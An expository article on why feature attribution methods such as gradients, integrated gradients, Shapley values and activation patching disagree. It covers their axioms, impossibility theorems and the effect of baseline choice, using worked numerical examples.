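# Disagreement among feature attribution methods and the choice of baseline

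## What an attribution score is

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. A part that contributed a lot to the output gets a high score, a part that contributed little gets a score near zero, and in many methods a part that lowered the output gets a negative score. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the scores measure how much each fact about an applicant influenced the decision on that applicant. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and people usually display the scores as a saliency map, an image in which the pixels that mattered stand out. Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same model and input, and much of this disagreement comes from how the methods are defined.

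### Inside a network

A neural network calculates its output from a list of numbers. Each number in the list is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel or an applicant's income. The network multiplies the features by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are mostly right. Attribution methods analyze the trained network, whose weights no longer change.

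The model produces an output score, or logit, for each possible answer. An image classifier has a logit for "camera" and another for "butterfly"; a language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Anyone explaining an output has to choose between explaining a logit and explaining a probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on saliency maps, used logits because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

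The network's components sit between its input and its output. A neuron is a small component that produces a single number. An attention head is a larger component, found in language models, that carries information from one position in the text to another. A component's activation is the value it produces on a given input. The activations change when the input changes, but the weights stay the same.

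If one feature changes by a small amount while the others stay fixed, the change in the output divided by the change in the feature approximates the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. The ratio approaches the gradient as the change in the feature shrinks to zero. A forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the network, computes the output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, which gives the gradient for every feature and activation at once. Training uses the same method to find out how to change the weights, whereas an attribution method leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input.

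### Three scores for input features

The simplest score is the gradient itself:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the output and xᵢ is the value of the feature. Simonyan and his co-authors approximated the network near a given image with a linear function whose coefficients are the gradients, then ranked the pixels by the absolute values of those coefficients. A pixel ranks high if a small change to it would change the class score a lot.

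A feature's contribution depends on its value as well as its coefficient, however. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who invests sums x1 and x2 and has 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 after ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so another dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much to the final capital as another dollar in the first. If the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each coefficient by the sum invested attributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders even though the model is linear, and neither is wrong. The gradient helps to decide where to invest the next dollar, while the product shows how much of the final capital came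 from each investment.

The product is the second score, gradient×input:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes much the same distinction and recommends comparing scores within each kind, since the two kinds capture different aspects of a model. Low agreement between a local and a global score may therefore only mean that they measure different things.

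Gradient×input also uses zero as its point of comparison, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, even though the user never chose it. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), gradient×input approximates, to first order, the change in the output if the input goes to zero. It does this by extending the slope at the input in a straight line to zero.

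In a neural network the slope rarely stays the same all the way down. Integrated gradients (IG), the third score, measures the slope along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the real input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, usually between 20 and 300.

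The user picks the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent, and that a network needs a baseline input to represent that absence. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. They also concede that an image of random noise contains no objects either, so black is one of several candidates, and the choice can reverse the ranking of the features. Shrikumar and colleagues guide the choice with the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and the answer depends on the user's purpose and can't be found in the network.

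### A function small enough to work by hand

An example is the function f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2. The first term rises with x1 until x1 reaches 1, then stays level. Sundararajan and colleagues use this term, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as an example of a network with one unit. (A ReLU, the most common of the simple fixed functions inside networks, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.) The second term rises by 0.3 for every unit of x2. The output is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 at the point (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

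At x1 = 2 the first term is flat, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 0. The gradient with respect to x2 is 0.3, which makes the full gradient (0, 0.3). Gradient×input is (2 × 0, 1 × 0.3), which is also (0, 0.3).

IG follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 on the first half of the line, where x1 is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5 and x1 changes by 2, so the score for x1 is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient with respect to x2 is 0.3 throughout and x2 changes by 1, so the score for x2 is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

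So only x2 matters by the first two scores, but by IG x1 matters more than three times as much as x2. Both descriptions of the function are correct, because the gradient covers small changes around the input while IG covers the whole path from the baseline to the input. A small change to x1 at the point (2, 1) has no effect, but most of the output comes from x1 having gone from 0 to 2.

The IG scores have one more property. They add up to 1.3, which is exactly the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This is completeness:

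sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

IG satisfies completeness for practically any network, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so users can check the arithmetic by adding up the scores. If the sum is off, the program took too few steps along the line. The gradient×input scores here add up to only 0.3, not 1.3. But completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. The scores (0.3, 1) would also add up to 1.3, and they would describe this function badly.

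### Saturation

The gradient failed in the example because of saturation, a flat stretch of the function where the gradient is near zero although the feature matters. This would be a minor worry if real networks seldom had such stretches near real inputs. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for them in a 22-layer image classifier. The network recognised a photograph of a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions to check whether the network relied on them, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997.

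A single photograph, chosen by the people proposing IG as the remedy, is little more than an illustration, but the same paper has broader evidence. The researchers raised the brightness of thirty random images from zero to normal and recorded the score of the winning class. The score flattened out for all thirty, in most cases at around a fifth of full brightness. The logits flattened too, so the softmax was not the cause. For this network, at least, a real photograph typically lies on the flat part of the curve.

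Removing a feature and measuring how the output changes is the obvious alternative to gradients, but it can also fail because of saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output reaches its maximum once the inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each, and removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to keep it at the maximum. Both methods therefore give each input a score of zero, even though removing both inputs would reduce the output to zero.

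The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share costs among the members of a group, deals with such cases by removing features in every possible combination. In the version with a baseline, all features start at their baseline values. Put them in a random order, switch them one after another to their actual values, and note how much the output changes when the turn of feature i comes. The average of that change over all orders is the feature's Shapley value:

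φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output with the features in S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the worked function, x1 adds 1 and x2 adds 0.3 in either order, so the Shapley values are (1, 0.3), the same as IG. When features interact, Shapley values and IG can differ. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, which is called efficiency in that setting. A fixed baseline is only one way to fill in the missing features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common alternatives: random draws from the data, draws that take the known features into account, and draws that follow the causal structure of the data.

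### Scores for internal components

The same kind of accounting works on the inside of a network, where the candidates for credit are attention heads or neurons. The standard method is activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Run the model first on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component with the saved one, let the rest of the calculation proceed, and see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeat for every component of interest. In a formula:

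effect of component c = m(run with the activation of c replaced) − m(ordinary run)

where m is whatever number the researcher uses to measure the behaviour, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

Activation patching is an actual experiment on the network, without approximation, but its result is still relative to a baseline, the replacement activation. This may come from another prompt, be zero, or be an average over many prompts. In the example, using the Louvre prompt as the baseline picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would pick out the components that register the language of the prompt.

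The drawback is cost, since every component needs a run of its own. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect of c = (replacement activation − original activation) · ∂m/∂(activation of c)

with the gradient taken on the ordinary run. (An activation may consist of many numbers, in which case the dot means to multiply them pair by pair and add up.) Two forward passes and one backward pass deliver the estimate for every component at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents the method as a tool for exploration, good for producing hypotheses that slower and stricter experiments can then check.

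With a replacement activation of zero, the estimate is gradient×input with the sign reversed, and it has the same problem where the function is flat. The worked function shows this if x1 and x2 stand for the activations of two components. The patching scores are negative because they measure the change in output when a component is removed, and here the output falls.

| Score at (2, 1) | Calculation | x1 | x2 |
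|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient×input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | 0 | 0.3 |
| IG from (0, 0) | distance × average gradient | 1 | 0.3 |
| Activation patching, replacement 0 | f with xᵢ at 0, minus f | −1 | −0.3 |
| Attribution patching, replacement 0 | (0 − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ | 0 | −0.3 |

Setting x1 to zero lowers the function's output from 1.3 to 0.3, but attribution patching estimates a change of zero. Attribution patching can also miss important components in real language models.

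### What people do with the scores

Attribution scores can help debug a network. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they had different neighbours. A fault in the network's design had kept it from combining the information about atoms and bonds properly. This is about the strongest evidence a score can have, because anyone could confirm the fault by reading the architecture.

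Attribution scores are also used to find spurious cues, which are patterns that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. IG showed that the name "charles" had become a trigger for "yes or no" in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

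In medicine, the hope is that a saliency map will help a doctor judge a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan computed one for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and the scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than the molecule case. Ancona and colleagues warn that people prefer maps that match their expectations over maps that may reflect the network more accurately.

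Researchers who reverse-engineer networks use the patching scores to find the parts that produce a behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this localization a key step in reverse-engineering and activation patching a standard technique for it. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections inside a network by attribution patching and pruned the least important ones. The small set of components and connections that remains is a candidate circuit, which is supposed to carry out the task.

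In all of these cases, someone reads a number off a network and treats it as evidence. This is reasonable in one respect, because the number is reproducible. Two people who compute IG for the worked function from (0, 0) will both get (1, 0.3). But a different baseline or method can give a different number for the same function at the same point. Wang and colleagues explain that the network alone does not determine which scores to use, because there is only one prediction but as many unknown scores as features, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Can a researcher report an attribution score like an instrument reading, before any interpretation, or is choosing the method and baseline already part of the interpretation?

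## What mathematics says about why methods differ

Mathematicians can try to choose a method without running a network by writing down the properties a good score should have, called axioms, and looking for a method that has them all. If exactly one method qualified, the others would be wrong and their disagreement with it would matter little. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG in this way because they could think of no experiment that would distinguish between a faulty method, a faulty network and an artefact of the experiment's altered inputs. Their argument later needed repairs, and the repaired version singles out IG only if one accepts some less obvious axioms.

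### The axioms for integrated gradients

Completeness is one of the axioms. The others are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they are built.
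- Linearity: the scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The gradient fails the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. Methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this problem by passing the output backwards through the network with special rules for each layer, but they fail implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they see no reason for the scores to differ in that case. Their reasoning applies to scores for input features but not to scores for attention heads and neurons, since a researcher who scores components wants to know about the implementation.

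IG has all six properties, with an exception for completeness that comes up below. To show that it is the only sensible choice, Sundararajan and colleagues compared it with a wider family, the path methods. IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other routes are possible. If γ(t) is the point reached at time t, the score is

score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

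where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is changing. Their argument had two steps. They took from the economics of cost sharing a theorem by Friedman, by which path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

### Repairs to the uniqueness claim

Both steps have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, examined the step borrowed from economics. Friedman's theorem is about dividing a cost among people according to their demands, and it assumes that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, so features need negative scores too, and the theorem does not apply.

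A path method can give a feature a negative score even when raising that feature never lowers the output. This happens for the function f = x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), if the path runs once around the square before it stops: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). Feature x2 gains 1 each time it rises while x1 is 1, which happens twice. Feature x1 loses 1 when it falls while x2 is 1, and its other moves have no effect because x2 is 0. The scores are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and this path method satisfies the other three axioms as well. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature ever turns back, and these paths can't produce this kind of negative score.

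Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average over monotone paths. They left open whether the original axioms alone limit the methods to averages over paths of some kind, including paths with loops.

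The Shapley value, like IG, is an average over paths. Switching the features on one at a time traces a path along the edges of a box, and the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the features can be switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues knew this and decided against the Shapley value partly because it takes so much computing.

The symmetry step also failed, because other single paths preserve symmetry, as Lerma and Lucas found. The axiom applies only when two features equal each other at both the baseline and the input, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the step with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If the baseline and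 input differ in every feature, they can then be rescaled so that the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones. Symmetry now applies to every pair of features, so the path must run along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line of IG.

This proof singles out IG among methods that use one monotone path. Other proofs in the same paper cover a broader class of methods but need stronger axioms. One is proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features. For f = (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 2), with a baseline of zero, IG divides the total of 27 into 9 and 18, as the axiom requires. The Shapley value violates it by dividing the total into 10 and 17. The axiom makes sense for investors who put money into a common pot, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural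 for the features of a network.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The uniqueness claim now has a sound proof, but only for someone who wants scores that come from a single path, treat interchangeable features equally and don't depend on the features' units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is probably no single best method, and they expect other axioms, suitable for other purposes, to rule IG out.

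Even completeness has an exception. The function max(x1, x2) has a crease where the two features are equal, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along it. The partial derivatives don't exist there, so IG is undefined. IG is defined on either side of the crease, but its scores jump from one side to the other. It gives the whole output to x1 at (1, 0.99) and to x2 at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that the creases from ReLU and max functions can make IG oversensitive to small changes in the input, whereas a smoothly varying gradient limits how fast the scores can change.

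### Two complete answers from one baseline

Agreeing on a baseline would not end all disagreement among attribution methods, as the function f = x1·x2² shows. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the methods have an output of 1 to divide between x1 and x2.

Along the straight line, both features equal t. The gradient with respect to x1 is x2², or t², and its average from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The gradient with respect to x2 is 2·x1·x2, or 2t², and its average is 2/3. IG therefore gives (1/3, 2/3).

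The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be switched on one at a time. If x1 goes first, the output stays at 0 until x2 is switched on, so x2 gets the full credit of 1. If x2 goes first, x1 gets the full credit. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

Both answers are complete and defensible. The Shapley value splits credit equally between two features that have no effect without each other. IG gives each feature credit in proportion to the number of times it appears in the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's rule more equitable. Their example is a product of one feature to the hundredth power and another to the first, where the Shapley value still gives each feature half the credit.

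A change of variable makes the case for IG look weaker. Suppose that x2 is the side length of a square and the network receives the area u = x2² instead. The function becomes x1·u and nothing else changes, but IG now gives (1/2, 1/2). IG's attributions stay the same under a linear change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, but a nonlinear change, such as length to area, can alter them. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline stays the same under both kinds of change because it uses only the two end values of each feature.

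Other monotone paths give different scores. Along the curve x2 = x1ᵏ, the score of x1 is ∫₀¹ x²ᵏ dx = 1/(2k + 1). This is 1/3 for the straight line (k = 1) and 1/2, the same as the Shapley value, for k = 1/2. As k increases from near zero without limit, the score takes every value between 1 and 0. So even with a fixed baseline, the axioms of completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity allow any division of the credit for this function in which neither score is negative.

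Sundararajan and colleagues noted a similar case in their original paper. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is the smaller feature, and so determines the output, along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. They called the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective."

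If the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, the linearity, dummy and completeness axioms fix each feature's score at the change in its own term. The methods differ in how they score interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

### Different logits, same probabilities

The choice between explaining a logit and explaining a probability can also change the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), pointed out how much freedom the logits have. The softmax computes the probability of class k from the logits as

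pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator of the softmax and every term in its denominator by exp(g(x)). These factors cancel, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit fₖ changes from ∇fₖ to ∇fₖ + ∇g.

Suppose a classifier has the logits 2·x1 for "camera" and 2·x2 for "butterfly", and ignores x3, a corner pixel. Adding 5·x3 to both logits yields a classifier with identical predictions. But the corner pixel is now the brightest point in a saliency map of the "camera" logit, with a gradient of 5 compared with 2 for x1. IG doesn't remove this effect, because by linearity its scores for the new logit are the old scores plus the IG scores of 5·x3.

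Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this either, because the axiom compares networks by the output being explained, and the two classifiers have different logits. The usual training loss for classifiers is calculated from the probabilities, so it is the same for both. Other influences on training, such as a penalty on large weights, may favour one of them. The argument shows that a logit's gradient can include a term that has no effect on the classification, but it doesn't show that trained networks contain a large g.

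Users can avoid the problem by explaining a quantity that doesn't change with g, such as the difference between two logits, since (f₁ + g) − (f₂ + g) = f₁ − f₂. The Colosseum example uses such a difference, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A probability or its logarithm also works, but it depends on the other classes, which is why Simonyan and his co-authors preferred logits.

### Attribution as local approximation

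Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju gave a more general account of the disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They argued that many attribution methods replace the network near an input with a linear function and report its coefficients. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of points where they compare the linear function with the network, and in the loss, which measures how badly the two fit.

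IG fits this description once each feature's score is divided by the feature's change from the baseline, which gives the average gradient along the line. The mean of a set of numbers is the single value with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the average gradient is the best constant approximation, by that measure, to the gradients along the line. SmoothGrad solves the same problem for gradients at copies of the input with random noise added. LIME also uses random points around the input, but it fits a linear function to the network's outputs instead of its gradients.

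| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | points ever closer to the input | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus random noise | slopes |
| IG | line from baseline to input | slopes |
| LIME | random points around the input | outputs |
| Shapley value | input with some features at the baseline | outputs, with special weights |

This account explains how the gradient and IG can both be right about min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1). The gradient's coefficient of 0 for x1 is exact wherever x1 is above 1. IG's average slope of 0.5 is the best single slope for the whole line from the baseline, although the function doesn't have that slope at any point on the line.

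Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Every linear function has a largest error in approximating the model over the whole input space. Let d be the smallest of these largest errors. However well an explanation fits the model in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. This follows from the definition of d, because every linear function is off by at least d somewhere, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains such a point.

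For the example, let x1 range from 0 to 2. The straight line closest to min(x1, 1) is 0.25 + 0.5·x1, which is off by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2, so d is 0.25. The flat line given by the gradient at x1 = 2 matches the function for x1 above 1 but is off by 1 at x1 = 0.

The theorem rules out a linear explanation that fits a curved function well everywhere. It doesn't apply to a linear network, where d is zero, and it allows an explanation that is accurate throughout the region the user cares about if the network is close to linear there. A user therefore has to choose a region before asking which method is best, and that choice can't be derived from the mathematics.

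### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know if a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can't answer such questions reliably without further assumptions. These methods include IG and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value that averages over baselines drawn from data.

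The simplest case is a network with a single feature. Completeness then fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), which doesn't include the slope at x. The functions below all have baseline x′ = 0 and input x = 1.

| Function | Near x = 1 | Complete score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | rises | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | falls | 1 | −1 |
| 1.25x up to 0.8, then 1 | flat | 1 | 0 |
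| 1 − 0.25x up to 0.8, then x | rises | 0 | 1 |

A feature can score 1 whether the function rises, falls or stays level at the input, and it can score 0 even when the function responds strongly to it. All complete methods give these same scores, so choosing a different complete method would not remove this ambiguity.

The full theorem extends this to networks with many features, and Bilodeau and colleagues set it up as a statistical test. A user sees the scores for an input x and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ in either direction, for instance "it rises" and "it falls". The test's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all networks that fit the hypothesis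 assumed to be true. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, and with any other way of guessing without the scores, specificity and sensitivity still sum to 1.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around x, and some of the baseline lies outside the window from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. If the baseline is a single input, it has to be outside the window.
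- The class of possible networks is rich enough to contain functions that behave as either hypothesis describes inside the window and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Linearity here means that if a function is a sum of terms with one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own term alone. Under these conditions, for any test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

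specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof follows the pattern of the table and builds one network for each hypothesis. Inside the window, the function of feature j behaves as the hypothesis says. Outside the window, it continues in a straight line with a slope still to be chosen. By linearity, the score of feature j depends only on this one-feature function. By completeness, the score equals the function's value at x minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average value over the baselines if there are many. Changing the slope changes the baseline value but nothing inside the window, so the right slope can produce any score. The slopes can therefore be chosen so that the two networks have identical scores, even though they differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. A test that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the networks, so any gain in accuracy on one is an equal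 loss on the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks: testing whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature (algorithmic recourse), and detecting reliance on spurious features such as the watermark. They also cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated benefit of the treatment. That inference is unsafe in general because positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. But the theorem fits this example only loosely, since it is stated for continuous features and removing a criterion looks like a yes-or-no change.

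A worst-case theorem may matter little in practice if training rarely produces the networks on which the methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues address this concern in two ways. For a simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient, they show that, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete score differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the methods' predictions with what happened when they moved a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. Every method was near chance on images, but this result is less informative than it sounds because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, and few users care about the effect of one pixel.

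The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of IG and SHAP, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. It holds even in the one-feature case, where all complete methods agree. Later papers have described the theorem too broadly. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

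Users still have several options. The gradient passes the test perfectly if the window is small enough, although it fails under saturation, when the question concerns the distance from the baseline. Complete scores still divide up the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so they can help a user account for that difference. A user can also move the baseline into the window, where the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. With a baseline of 0.9, the first three functions in the table have scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which show what each function does near 1.

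A user who moves the baseline closer is, in effect, querying the function at nearby points, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this directly. To test whether the output responds to a feature, they suggest changing the feature at random many times and running the network each time. If the output can change only so fast, and that limit is known, a response of a given size must extend over some minimum width, so each random query has a fixed chance of landing there. The chance of missing it every time shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. The same limit doesn't make complete and linear methods reliable.

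The drawback is that this can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider networks whose output changes by more than 1 percent when ten pixels of a watermark change by 5 percent. They calculate that around 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of these networks, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. The user also has to know which question to ask, and people often turn to a saliency map because they don't yet know.

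### Rankings across retrained networks

All the results so far concern one fixed function. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) examines the disagreement that arises when several equally good models are trained on the same data. It considers features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other. Its example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. The two features carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another run with a different random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the debt ratio.

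A ranking of features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. It is faithful if it reflects the model it describes, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. (This completeness is unrelated to scores adding up to a difference in output.) Suppose that one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for the first model and the debt ratio first for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied.

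The conclusion follows almost immediately once such a pair of models exists, so the main question is how often such pairs occur. If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data and the training procedure, retraining will favour each half the time. For less symmetrical cases, Caraker and colleagues derive how unequal the scores become in different kinds of model. With gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, the favoured feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.8, this is about 2.8. In random forests, which build their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

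Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Lean can't verify that the assumptions describe real models, and the formula for gradient boosting depends on several, including that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it. The preprint also misstates earlier work. It credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although IG has both properties.

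It is still possible to rank the features of a single trained model faithfully, but the theorem gives reason not to treat that ranking as a fact about the data or about the next model trained on them. For users who need stability, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a rejected applicant may want to know about the one model that made the decision.

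## Experiments that change the input baseline

For the function min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at the input (2, 1), IG gives x1 and x2 the scores (1, 0.3) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 0.3) from the baseline (1.5, 0). Changing only the baseline reduces x1's score to zero because the first term has already reached its limit at x1 = 1.5, so the gradient with respect to x1 is zero along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Completeness holds in both cases, since the scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. The output is 1.3 at the input and 1 at (1.5, 0), and x2 accounts for the whole difference of 0.3.

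The baseline determines the line along which IG averages the gradient, and this is what changed the score of x1 here. It also determines the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) that multiplies the average. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, this factor is zero, so the feature's score is zero however much it matters to the network.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the model predicts a high risk for a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, IG with a baseline of zeros still gives blood sugar a score of 0, because the patient's value equals the baseline. Yet a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal.

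Images have the same problem. A black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, and the map that Sturmfels and colleagues computed for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. They concede that a baseline is meant to work like this, since a missing feature should not get a high score. It becomes a problem when the value that stands for "missing" also carries information.

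Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained networks to tell melanoma from two benign kinds of lesion. They used random noise as the baseline. A black image is a common baseline for photographs of the retina, but black is also a typical colour of melanoma. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between input and baseline, is close to zero across a dark lesion, so the lesion would get almost no credit for the diagnosis.

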